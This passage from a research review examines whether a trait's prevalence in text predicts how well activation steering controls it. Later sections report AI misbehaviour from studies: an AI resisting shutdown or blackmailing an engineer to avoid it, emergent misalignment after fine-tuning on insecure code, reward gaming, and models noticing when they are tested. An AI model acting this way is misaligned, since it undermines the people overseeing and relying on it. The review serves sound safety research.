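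If the code is nonlinear, however, splitting the trait into kinds might not give a researcher an obvious direction to use. Suppose the activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the trait is present and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both groups average (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction, although a small neural network could tell the groups apart perfectly. Rarity could plausibly contribute, since Merullo and colleagues found that facts that rarely appear in training text are represented less linearly. To test for a nonlinear code, researchers could check whether a nonlinear classifier beats a linear one on examples that neither was trained on.

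Poor examples can make a trait look diffuse even if the model represents it well. The questions may be badly written, or the model may refuse to act out the trait, as gpt-oss-20b did with evil. Having too few examples can also make the direction unstable, though Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for most behaviours. Rarity in text matters if the model has seen too little of a behaviour to write convincing examples of it. Researchers can check for this by using examples from another source, such as human writers or a different model. If those examples yield a direction that works, the original model represented the trait but had difficulty performing it.

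## Direct comparisons of prevalence and steerability

Only one study seems to have compared how common words are in text with how well steering towards them works. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) steered a model towards nine topics and found a correlation of just 0.11 between word frequency and steerability. We can learn very little from this, because nine topics are too few to rule out even a strong relationship, and topics such as religion and money aren't dispositions. Larger surveys of traits provide only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't count how often each trait appears in text.

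### Nine topics

This study used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them to process each token. Athmaram and colleagues recorded which expert the router ranked highest at each layer for words about a topic, such as "prayer" and "scripture" for religion. They then raised the router's scores for those experts in 16 middle layers while the model continued neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about". They chose the experts using Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones, to make sure the model wasn't just repeating the words used to choose the experts.

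The steerability score is the probability of a topic's words under steering, divided by their probability when randomly chosen experts get the same boost. Religion scored 20, money 6.3 and law 2.4. Steering did not work reliably for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time.

The researchers were testing nearly the opposite of the prevalence hypothesis, namely that topics with rarer words are easier to steer. Religion counts against that idea, because its words had a higher baseline probability than those of most other topics. But the correlation of 0.11 doesn't support prevalence either. To see how uncertain it is, one can convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly bell-shaped:

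$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1.11}{0.89} = 0.110, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.408$$

The 95% interval for $z$ is 0.110 ± 1.96 × 0.408, or −0.69 to 0.91, which converts to a correlation between −0.60 and 0.72. Common topics could therefore be much easier or much harder to steer than rare ones. With nine points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so if the true value were 0.3, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in eight. The interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes roughly normal data, whereas religion scores three times as high as any other topic.

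The score may also be biased against common topics. A word with a probability of one in ten can become at most 10 times more likely, while a word with a probability of one in a thousand can become 20 times more likely. Athmaram and colleagues give a similar explanation for why money steering had no effect on a second list of money words. Those words are already common in neutral text, so their probability has little room to rise.

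Steering raised the probability of religion words from about 0.1% to 0.8%, but the generated text stayed largely the same. Steering the format of the text worked much better. When the researchers pushed a colon in computer code towards the experts that handle colons in clock times, the share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%. They suggest that one digit makes the next more likely, while topic words don't reinforce themselves. Dispositions may behave more like digits, since a rude opening makes further rudeness more likely. If so, results for topics may poorly predict how well dispositions can be steered.

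The other work that uses corpus counts addresses the question less directly. Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and successful edits, but they studied factual relations rather than dispositions. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text, which provides better evidence of causation but covers only one trait.

Crowding among feature directions could link prevalence to steering, and it may even make a feature easier to steer. In *Look Before You Steer*, sparse-autoencoder features with many close neighbours needed smaller coefficients to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points (rank correlation −0.55 across 73 features in Gemma-2-9B). The proposed explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, some of which also increase refusal. If rare traits share crowded space, small pushes might therefore be enough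 to steer them, but the effects would be less specific than for common traits. This is speculative, because the study selected features related to refusal and didn't count how often the matching concepts occur in text.

### Famous people steer badly

The 50 behaviours that Bas and Novak tested in Llama 3.1 8B were of five kinds: personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception and power seeking, stock characters such as pirates and vegans, matters of style, and public figures such as Albert Einstein and Marie Curie. The table gives the judge's average trait scores for four of these groups, with prompting for comparison:

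| Kind of behaviour | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering a model to imitate Einstein works poorly despite the large amount of text about him, which suggests that the amount of text about something doesn't determine how well it steers. A simple prompt to imitate famous people scores 89.1, so the model clearly has enough information to do it. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's manner but can't supply the facts that make up an identity.

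Most text about Einstein describes him, and very little is written in his voice, so prevalence might still predict steerability if we count examples of people acting like him instead of mentions of his name. This defence is reasonable, but it means abandoning the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a word count is enough.

The 90.8 for personality traits is also less impressive than it looks, because it is the score after steering, not the increase that steering produced. Bas and Novak compare steering with prompting, not with the unsteered model. In the study by Feng and colleagues, an unsteered Qwen model already scored above 90 for being dependable, compassionate and calm. Llama may also start high on similar traits, in which case steering added little to its score.

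Bas and Novak also got a different ranking when they varied the coefficient. Stock characters and style had the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Bas and Novak don't explain why this differs from the averages in their table. Public figures came last in both comparisons, so that result is the safest to rely on.

The same study found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval is about −0.32 to 0.24, which is hard to reconcile with the correlations of around 0.7 that Bhattarai and Alhanai report for their signal-to-noise ratio. But the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak define separation once as the difference between activations and once as the difference between trait scores. If they used trait scores, they measured how well their prompts brought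 out the trait, which may be only weakly related to the activations. If they used activations, they measured a raw distance that doesn't account for how scattered the examples are.

Raw distance could also fail to predict steerability because a longer direction gives a bigger push, which may help at a coefficient of 1 but ruin the text at 10. Averaging over both coefficients would hide any relationship. Bas and Novak also found that the distance shrank and steering improved as they added examples, so part of the distance in small samples is probably noise.

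### Fifty-three traits and where they start

The survey by Zeng and colleagues shows how much depends on a trait's starting score. The traits that didn't count as steerable were either natural, meaning that they already scored at least 70 out of 100 and gained no more than ten points, or intractable, meaning that they started low and stayed low. The table counts the steerable, natural and intractable traits, in that order, and gives the average gain:

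| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | Gain | gpt-oss-20b | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General character and style | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| Carrying out tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The figures for gpt-oss-20b exclude the trait "evil". When a model refused to act out a trait, failure to extract a direction for that trait did not show that the model lacked one.

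Very few traits were intractable. Most of the variation is between traits the model already shows and traits it can be pushed to show. The starting score alone predicted the label for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. This is partly because the labels are defined using the starting score, but it still means that a study of gains will mostly measure defaults unless it corrects for them.

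Those defaults seem to come largely from post-training. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 therapist traits desirable and ten undesirable. All six traits that were natural in both models were among the desirable ones, and none of the undesirable traits was natural. Patience and respect are presumably common in text, but steering barely increased them because the models already showed them.

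Some of the traits that steered best have obscure names. In Qwen3-8B, the five largest gains were for being hyperbolic (42 points), impolite (41), protocol-rigid (39), hallucinating (39) and enmeshed (37). "Enmeshed" here describes a therapist who takes on a patient's feelings as their own. Nobody has counted these traits in Qwen's training data, but "enmeshed" is surely much rarer than "impolite", and their gains differ by only four points. This is mild evidence against word counts as a predictor of steerability, though not against counts of the behaviour itself, since plenty of people in novels and on forums become too involved in someone else's troubles.

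The test questions also affect the measured gain. Steering gpt-oss-20b towards humour lowered its humour score by 27 points, but one of the questions was "Tell me a joke." An unsteered model will already be funny in reply to that, so steering has more room to lower the score than to raise it. Each gain was also averaged over five to seven layers, so a trait that steers well at only one layer could look intractable.

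Finally, Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, using all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one dominated, and in 40 both fell by more than 20 points compared with steering each trait alone. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits. They see natural traits as anchors that keep the text stable. A simpler reading is that the model shows natural traits by default, so these traits can stay strong even if their directions stop working in combination. Overlap between directions explained little, since the average cosine was 0.24 for pairs in which both traits fell and 0.13 for pairs in which both stayed strong.

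### Surface features and abstract ones

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts at three levels of abstraction. The lowest level covers surface features such as emojis, capital letters and bullet points. The middle level, which is the closest to dispositions, covers features of discourse such as sarcasm, empathy and scepticism. The highest covers personas, topics and overall framing.

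A judge model labelled each answer as too weakly steered, successful or incoherent, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators. With directions built by subtracting averages, the success rate was 9% to 12% for surface features, 21% to 30% for the middle level and 20% to 27% for the highest level, depending on the model. These rates look low because they average over 45 steering strengths, many of which were far too weak or too strong.

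Lower-case writing, exclamation marks and the word "because" are very common in training text, so the poor results for surface features don't fit a simple prevalence account. But the same level includes instructions such as "exactly 3 bullet points", which require a model to count, and a fixed steering push carries no information about when to stop. Some features at this level are also rarer, such as blocks of YAML, a data format.

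Fan and colleagues made the comparison fairer by excluding any combination of prompt and concept for which the unsteered answer already succeeded, so steering isn't credited with what the model did by default. But this leaves different prompts for different concepts. If a model usually writes formally, the prompts left for testing formality are the unusual ones on which it didn't, and those may be harder to steer. The model's defaults can therefore still affect the comparison.

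### What could hide or imitate an effect

A correlation between prevalence and steerability could be misleading in either direction. Headroom would tend to hide a real effect, because many traits that people like to write about are also traits that developers want in an assistant. Suppose steering raises "kind" from 90 to 98 and "obsequious" from 10 to 50. The gains are 8 and 40 points, so the rarer word appears to steer much better. If we divide each gain by the room available, kindness gained 80% of what it could and obsequiousness only 44%:

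$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{s_{\text{steered}} - s_0}{100 - s_0}$$

Here $s_0$ is the score before steering. The correction becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, where a change from 95 to 97 counts as 40% of the possible increase. It works best for traits that start well below the maximum.

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured how far 32 traits shifted from their baselines, though they steered with prompts instead of activations. Their index divides the shift by the width of the whole scale, so a trait that starts 90% of the way up can score at most about 0.1 when steered upwards. Scores therefore still depend on how much room a trait has to move. One statement in the prompt moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards a trait but 0.56 away from it, so a fair test should steer each trait both ways.

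Post-training can hide a link between prevalence and steerability even when steering has plenty of room to increase a trait. If many of the traits that developers suppress are common in text, as malice is, a study of assistants could find no correlation, or a negative one, even if common traits had the most effective steering directions after pretraining.

Behavioural simplicity could instead make prevalence and steerability correlate without one causing the other. Rudeness can show in two words, while irony may need a paragraph of context. If simple behaviours are both easier to write about and easier to steer, the two measures will rise together.

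Some targets require factual knowledge as well as a manner. Imitating Marie Curie requires knowing about her work, and being a good doctor requires knowing medicine. Billa also found that a model can hold facts in a form that subtracting averages doesn't capture. Mixing such targets with plain dispositions could make heavily documented people and professions look like evidence that prevalence doesn't predict steerability, when the difficulty is recalling facts.

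The judge is perhaps the most worrying source of error, because it is a language model trained on much the same text as the steered model. It may detect common traits more reliably than rare ones, which would make scores rise more clearly for common traits even if steering changed the model equally for both. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may also give caricature higher scores than subtle expression. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge both of their models, one of which was gpt-oss-20b itself, but another judge gave similar curves on the three traits they checked.

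### Designing a proper test

A proper test needs many more than nine points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level, the number of traits should be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(0.3)}\right)^2 + 3 = \left(\frac{2.80}{0.310}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 85$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A correlation of 0.3 may sound unambitious, but it is about what the hypothesis should lead us to expect. If prevalence affects steering only through the coherence of the direction, and the relationships are linear, the overall correlation is the product of the two links. On the persona questions that Bhattarai and Alhanai used, the second link was between 0.58 and 0.81. To get 0.3 overall, the first link would have to be about 0.4 to 0.5.

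Eighty-five traits is a minimum. Testing each of the four prevalence measures separately requires a correction for multiple comparisons, which raises the number to about 120. Measurement error raises it further. If the steerability scores had a reliability of 0.7 and the prevalence counts 0.8, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.22, and detecting it would take about 155 traits even with a single prevalence measure. The researchers should also choose traits from different clusters of meaning, because near-synonyms such as "kind" and "kindly" will have almost the same direction and so add less information than unrelated traits.

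The choice of traits matters as much as the number. The list of 2,818 adjectives is a good source, but in a random sample, frequency would be confounded with other properties, such as how complicated or admirable a trait is. A better design would divide the words into frequency bands, each ten times as common as the last, and choose a similar mix of simple and complicated, admirable and unpleasant traits from each. Most traits should be common enough to pass the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found for facts, so that the test can show whether more text still improves steering above them. The test should also include a few dispositions that have no common name, since word counts will miss them.

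The model should be a base model with public training data, such as OLMo-3-7B. A base model has not been post-trained, which avoids most of the suppression and many of the assistant's defaults. The researchers could extract the directions from unfinished stories, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did. Counting words at this scale is practical, since the search by Merullo and colleagues took roughly a day on 900 processors.

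Behaviour that a passage shows but doesn't name will be harder to count. In the earlier example of accepting shutdown, a classifier found 90 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. A second classifier with the same error rates, applied only to those results, would leave about 81 real cases and 100 false ones, few enough for people to read. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, so people should also check a sample of the passages each one rejected.

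When steering, the researchers should scale every push to the size of the model's activations, use several strengths in both directions and compare traits at the same level of coherence. They should report the share of headroom alongside the slope for each prompt. At least two judge models from different developers should score the answers. People should also rate some answers for every trait, because a judge that recognises rudeness accurately may be poor at recognising obsequiousness. Where possible, the test should include choices, such as how much money a model gives away, as well as words.

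To control for simplicity, the researchers could measure how much text people need to read before they recognise each trait, how well the examples agree, and how cleanly they separate. If prevalence works as the hypothesis proposes, it should predict these measures, and its correlation with steerability should mostly disappear after controlling for them. If the correlation remains, prevalence must affect steering in some other way, or something else must affect both.

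The researchers could then repeat the steering after each stage of post-training. If prevalence and steerability correlate in the base model but the correlation weakens in the assistant, that would suggest that some traits are hard to steer because of preference training rather than a lack of text. If even the base model shows no correlation across 120 or more traits, it would be hard to defend the claim that prevalence has a large effect, at least for traits common enough to have names.

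## Safety-relevant traits that are rare in text

Several of the dispositions that matter most to AI safety have no common name or appear mainly in fiction. If prevalence determines how well a disposition can be steered, these should be among the hardest to steer. Yet corrigibility, which has one of the rarest names, steers well on the standard tests. The directions used in those tests may, however, represent something far more common than corrigibility, such as a willingness to say yes.

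### Three kinds of rarity

The words "sycophancy" and "manipulation" are fairly rare in text, but the behaviours they describe are very common. Con men, cult leaders and jealous spouses manipulate people in novels, court reports and advice columns.

Fiction has many characters, both human and machine, who scheme and seek power, but there are few records of real AI systems doing either. A steering direction for scheming may therefore capture how fictional villains talk, which might have little to do with how a real system would behave.

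Examples of an AI accepting shutdown, noticing that it is being tested, or gaming a reward (getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure) are rare in both fiction and records of AI conduct, at least in the text that older models learned from. Like accepting correction, noticing tests and gaming rewards are more common if human examples count, such as pupils who recognise an exam or salespeople who book fake orders to meet a target. These assessments of rarity are based on judgement rather than counts.

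### Corrigibility and its companions in Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered two Llama 2 chat models on seven behaviours, and much of the later work on these traits builds on their study. They derived each direction from two-choice questions, much as Braun and colleagues later did, and scaled all the directions to the same length.

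Most of the questions came from a set Anthropic had published for testing AI risks. One corrigibility question, for example, is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. "Myopic reward" means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

The table gives the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour in the 13-billion-parameter model, over 50 new questions, and GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers by the 7-billion-parameter model. (The rating scale nominally runs from 1 to 10, but some averages are below 1, so GPT-4 must have given some zeros.)

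| Behaviour | Choice: −1 | 0 | +1 | Open-ended: −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
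| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

On the multiple-choice questions, steering produced 60% of the possible increase in corrigibility, a larger share than for any other behaviour, while sycophancy fell slightly. In open-ended answers, myopic reward and corrigibility gained the most. If prevalence alone determined how well a behaviour can be steered, we would expect roughly the opposite, since flattery is far more common in text than accepting changes to one's goals. But seven behaviours are very few, and the sycophancy questions tested flattery narrowly because they came from sets about politics and language research. Impatience, the human counterpart of myopic reward, is also very common.

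It is unclear whether a high survival-instinct score means accepting shutdown or resisting it. In the study's appendix, the positive prompt for this trait makes the model happy to be turned off, so a high score would mean accepting shutdown. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) also defines survival instinct as comfort with being turned off. *OPIUM* (2026), which says it follows the same early study, defines it as resisting shutdown. The Llama 2 result still shows that steering can change answers about shutdown, but survival-instinct scores from different papers may measure opposite traits.

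### Results since then

Later studies mostly reuse these questions and also find that corrigibility responds to steering. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tested whether steering could overcome a system prompt that called for the opposite of the trait. The corrigibility score was 0.00 without steering, 0.28 with the method from the Llama 2 study, 0.43 with the paper's own method and 0.01 with a third method. For myopic reward, the same three methods raised the score from 0.01 to 0.73, 0.56 and 0.10 respectively. So how well a rare trait steers can depend heavily on the method. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, steering towards corrigibility against such a prompt had raised the score only from 0.53 to 0.59.

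Individual answers help show what these scores measure. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B whether it was willing to be changed to write in the style of a particular book. At a coefficient of 2, the model answered that it was ready for a challenge and asked for more details, and the judge gave it the highest score for corrigibility. At a coefficient of 10, it repeated the same eager question over and over. The judge still rated this as corrigible, so the researchers also score fluency.

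*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) asked a model to consent to having its goals revised. Under three of the four steering methods, the model answered with the same sentence, a "yes" followed by the wording of the question. This answer meets the tests' definition of the trait, but a model that agreed to everything would also give it.

### Borrowing a neighbour's direction

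Subtracting averages recovers whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may include a more common trait. Suppose that answers accepting a change differ from answers refusing it by 1 unit along a corrigibility direction $r$ and by 3 units along an agreeableness direction $n$. If $r$ and $n$ have length 1 and are at right angles, the result is

$$v = r + 3n, \qquad \cos(v, r) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.32, \qquad \cos(v, n) = \frac{3}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.95$$

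A researcher would label $v$ "corrigibility", but adding it moves the model three times as far towards agreeableness as towards corrigibility. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because every pair contains both differences. The measures that predict good steering would also be high despite this problem, because the differences are consistent across pairs and the positive and negative examples separate cleanly.

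The two traits lead to different behavior when someone with no authority over a system asks to change it, or when the people responsible for it want a change it disagrees with. An agreeable model accepts the first request, and may also politely accept the second but fail to carry it out. A model's consent to a harmless change of style doesn't show how it would behave in either case.

Steering directions for these traits may also overlap with refusal. *OPIUM* studies how steering towards useful traits affects a model's handling of harmful requests, and it uses corrigibility and survival instinct because their side effects are strong. A direction that partly represents compliance with requests would have such effects, but side effects can also arise when directions don't overlap.

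When a rare trait involves wrongdoing, the most similar common trait is probably villainy. A steering direction for reward gaming, built by contrasting cheating answers with honest ones, could get much of its strength from the general difference between bad and good characters. Reward gaming would then look steerable because villains are common in text, even if it is rare itself.

### Emergent misalignment

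Fine-tuning is the best-studied example of this kind of borrowing. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it.

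Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for its cause inside the model. The feature that best steered the original model towards misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly in the pretraining data to quotes from morally questionable characters. They interpret it as representing a type of character with consistent traits, rather than a single trait. Text rarely describes someone slipping flawed code to a user who didn't ask for it, but characters who would do so are common.

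Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such features back to text more systematically. They studied four open models and found features whose strength changed when the models were fine-tuned on harmful data. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time in otherwise well-behaved models, and it could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. Among a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus, those linked to these features were often stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The study connects a type of text to a feature and that feature to behaviour, which few studies do, but it doesn't show that the amount of such text matters.

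But why would training on bad code make a model bad in general, when it could simply learn to write bad code? Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise the score of a harmful answer by 5. Moving one unit along an existing villainy direction raises it by 5, and moving one unit along a new direction for insecure code raises it by 1. If the model moves $a$ units along the former and $b$ along the latter, it needs

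$$5a + b = 5$$

Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the score, so $a$ grows five times as fast as $b$. Training ends with $a \approx 0.96$ and $b \approx 0.19$, and villainy supplies 4.8 of the 5 points. All the training examples are about code, so none of them penalises villainy on other subjects. If the villain direction has more influence because villains are common in pretraining text, then prevalence helps determine what the model learns from the narrow data.

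*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning dataset to see whether a model could fit the training data equally well but behave better on other topics. No strong run did, though such a solution may still exist. The model's activations before fine-tuning also predicted which test questions would later get misaligned answers, so the outcome seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

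Other results count against a single villainy direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions that different training sets produce. Those from advice and general chat were similar to one another, but had low and sometimes negative similarity to those from code. In a version of OLMo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced misalignment, but deleting one obtained from insecure code increased it.

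*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to superficial features of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately with a few good examples, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned repeatedly.

Fine-tuning on insecure code may misalign a model by damaging its ability to represent characters, rather than by selecting a bad one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models fine-tuned this way give answers that bunch near the top of the rating scale, unlike ordinary models playing toxic characters. This explanation is hard to reconcile with experiments in which steering one persona feature turns misalignment on and off, though both could be true of different models or different amounts of training.

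OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening features related to answering questions or giving advice can make a misaligned model behave well again. Weakening many of these features in a normal model does little to make it misaligned, whereas adjusting the villainous persona features can make a normal model misaligned or a misaligned one behave well. A direction that fails to steer a normal model may therefore still steer a misaligned one, and a test on only one kind of model would miss this.

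### Noticing a test

During training, a model could also acquire a disposition that hardly any text describes. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not anyone has written about it. Models may have developed evaluation awareness, the tendency to notice that they are being tested, partly this way.

Heidari and colleagues found a direction for evaluation awareness using only 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair were closely matched, except that one suggested an ordinary user and the other an evaluator. In all six models they studied, the direction separated benchmark questions from real users' messages to some extent, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction also worked in the pretrained versions of OLMo-3, so these models had learned something about what a test looks like from ordinary text.

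They then scored how openly the models mentioned being tested, on a scale from 0 to 3. Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Steering towards the test-like side raised the average by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in the final 7B version of OLMo-3, but only 0.2 in the 32B version. Qwen3-32B responded erratically and sometimes gave empty answers. Steering the other way had little effect, since the scores were already almost zero.

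This is a fair amount of control for such an obscure trait, but the direction may again partly represent a related concept, in this case the topic of testing. The prompts tell the model that it is talking to an evaluator, so it doesn't have to notice this itself. Steering may therefore make the model bring up tests without making it more aware of them. On individual prompts, the strength of the internal signal was also a poor predictor of whether the model mentioned a test (the rank correlations were below 0.19).

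Mentions of testing became more common with post-training. In OLMo-3 32B, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Part of the rise may come from the reasoning, which gives a model more room to comment on its situation.

The rates in the newest commercial models are far higher. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which a judge with access to the model's internal states linked test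 awareness to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hasn't said in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changes behaviour.

We can't tell from these figures where the awareness comes from. Newer models have been trained on more text about AI testing and on more tasks that look like tests, and either could be the source. The trait is now a default in at least one model, so steering has little room to increase it but a lot of room to reduce it. A count of how often people write about the trait would not have predicted this default or how much room steering has in each direction.

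### Traits that only show up in agents

Some dispositions have no name because nobody had seen them before AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for such traits without starting from a list of words. They collected 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, from 80 models.

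The study measured 318 features of each record, covering what the agent did at each step and the words it used. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, it kept the 79 features that were stable, held across tasks and differed between models. Factor analysis reduced these to two factors for actions and four for language.

The researchers gave the factors everyday names that fit only loosely. A "planful" agent says what it will do next at almost every step. A "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before acting. A "responsible" one writes as if working alongside the reader, with words like "we", "please" and "thanks", which has little to do with duty. An "energetic" agent narrates its own checking with cheerful interjections, a "talkative" one writes in full sentences instead of terse notes, and an "absolutist" one often uses words like "never" and "always".

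Training seems to strongly influence these factors. Newer models tend to score higher on planfulness (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and lower on the "responsible" factor (−0.68). Zhao and colleagues suggest that training for agent tasks rewards terse, planned work over conversation. The evidence is only correlational, and many of the 80 models come from the same few developers, so they aren't independent cases.

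The models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted their behaviour. The average absolute correlation between the factors and the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire was 0.11. Even the energetic factor and extraversion correlated at only 0.07, while in people, self-reported traits and matching behaviour typically correlate at about 0.30.

Zhao and colleagues' results show a weakness in any method that starts from a trait's name. If a researcher gave the persona-vector recipe the word "responsible", it would produce examples of dutiful, reliable behaviour, and the resulting direction might have nothing to do with the factor of that name. Zhao and colleagues didn't steer any models, though, and none of their six factors is itself a safety trait.

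## Ways to make a rare trait steerable

To steer a trait that is rare in text, such as corrigibility, a developer could add text about it to the training data, combine the directions of more common traits, build a direction into the model during training, or choose better examples for extracting a direction. Researchers have tried versions of all four, but most measured how a model behaves by default. A change in default behaviour doesn't show that the trait has become easier to steer.

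### Adding text about the trait

The most direct remedy is to make the trait more common in the training text. *Alignment Pretraining* used Claude Opus 4.5 to write questions, based on texts about AI safety, in which an AI must choose between two actions, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. For each of 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well and about as many in which it behaves badly. One model's training text included the good documents and another's included the bad ones, at about 1% of the text in each case. A third model trained on a corpus with most of the text about AI removed.

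The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training, on the questions that had matching documents and on 1,503 others that had none:

| Training text | Matching documents | No matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents improved answers to questions they didn't cover, while the bad ones had no effect outside the scenarios they described. The benefit also lasted through post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

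These figures measure propensity, or what a model tends to do without steering, so they don't show whether the added text made the direction for the trait better or worse. The researchers released their models and suggest activation steering as one use for them, so anyone could extract the trait's direction from all four and compare the slopes.

Anthropic already uses this kind of training on its commercial Claude models. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the values and character it wants them to have. Claude uses this document to write training data, including texts about the constitution and conversations in which it might be relevant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such data in scenarios where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about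 admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

Explanations seem to matter more than the number of examples. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test, its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. This is a problem for measures of prevalence that count every passage equally, because one passage that explains a choice may teach a model more than several that only show it.

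A description without examples does poorly too. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a seven-rule charter or by maximising profit. They trained models on documents about the charter, then fine-tuned them on examples of five of the rules. With the documents, GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two rules 53% of the time, up from 19%, while Gemma 3 27B improved less, reaching 37% from a starting rate of 26%. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed models following those two rules with documents that only described that behaviour.

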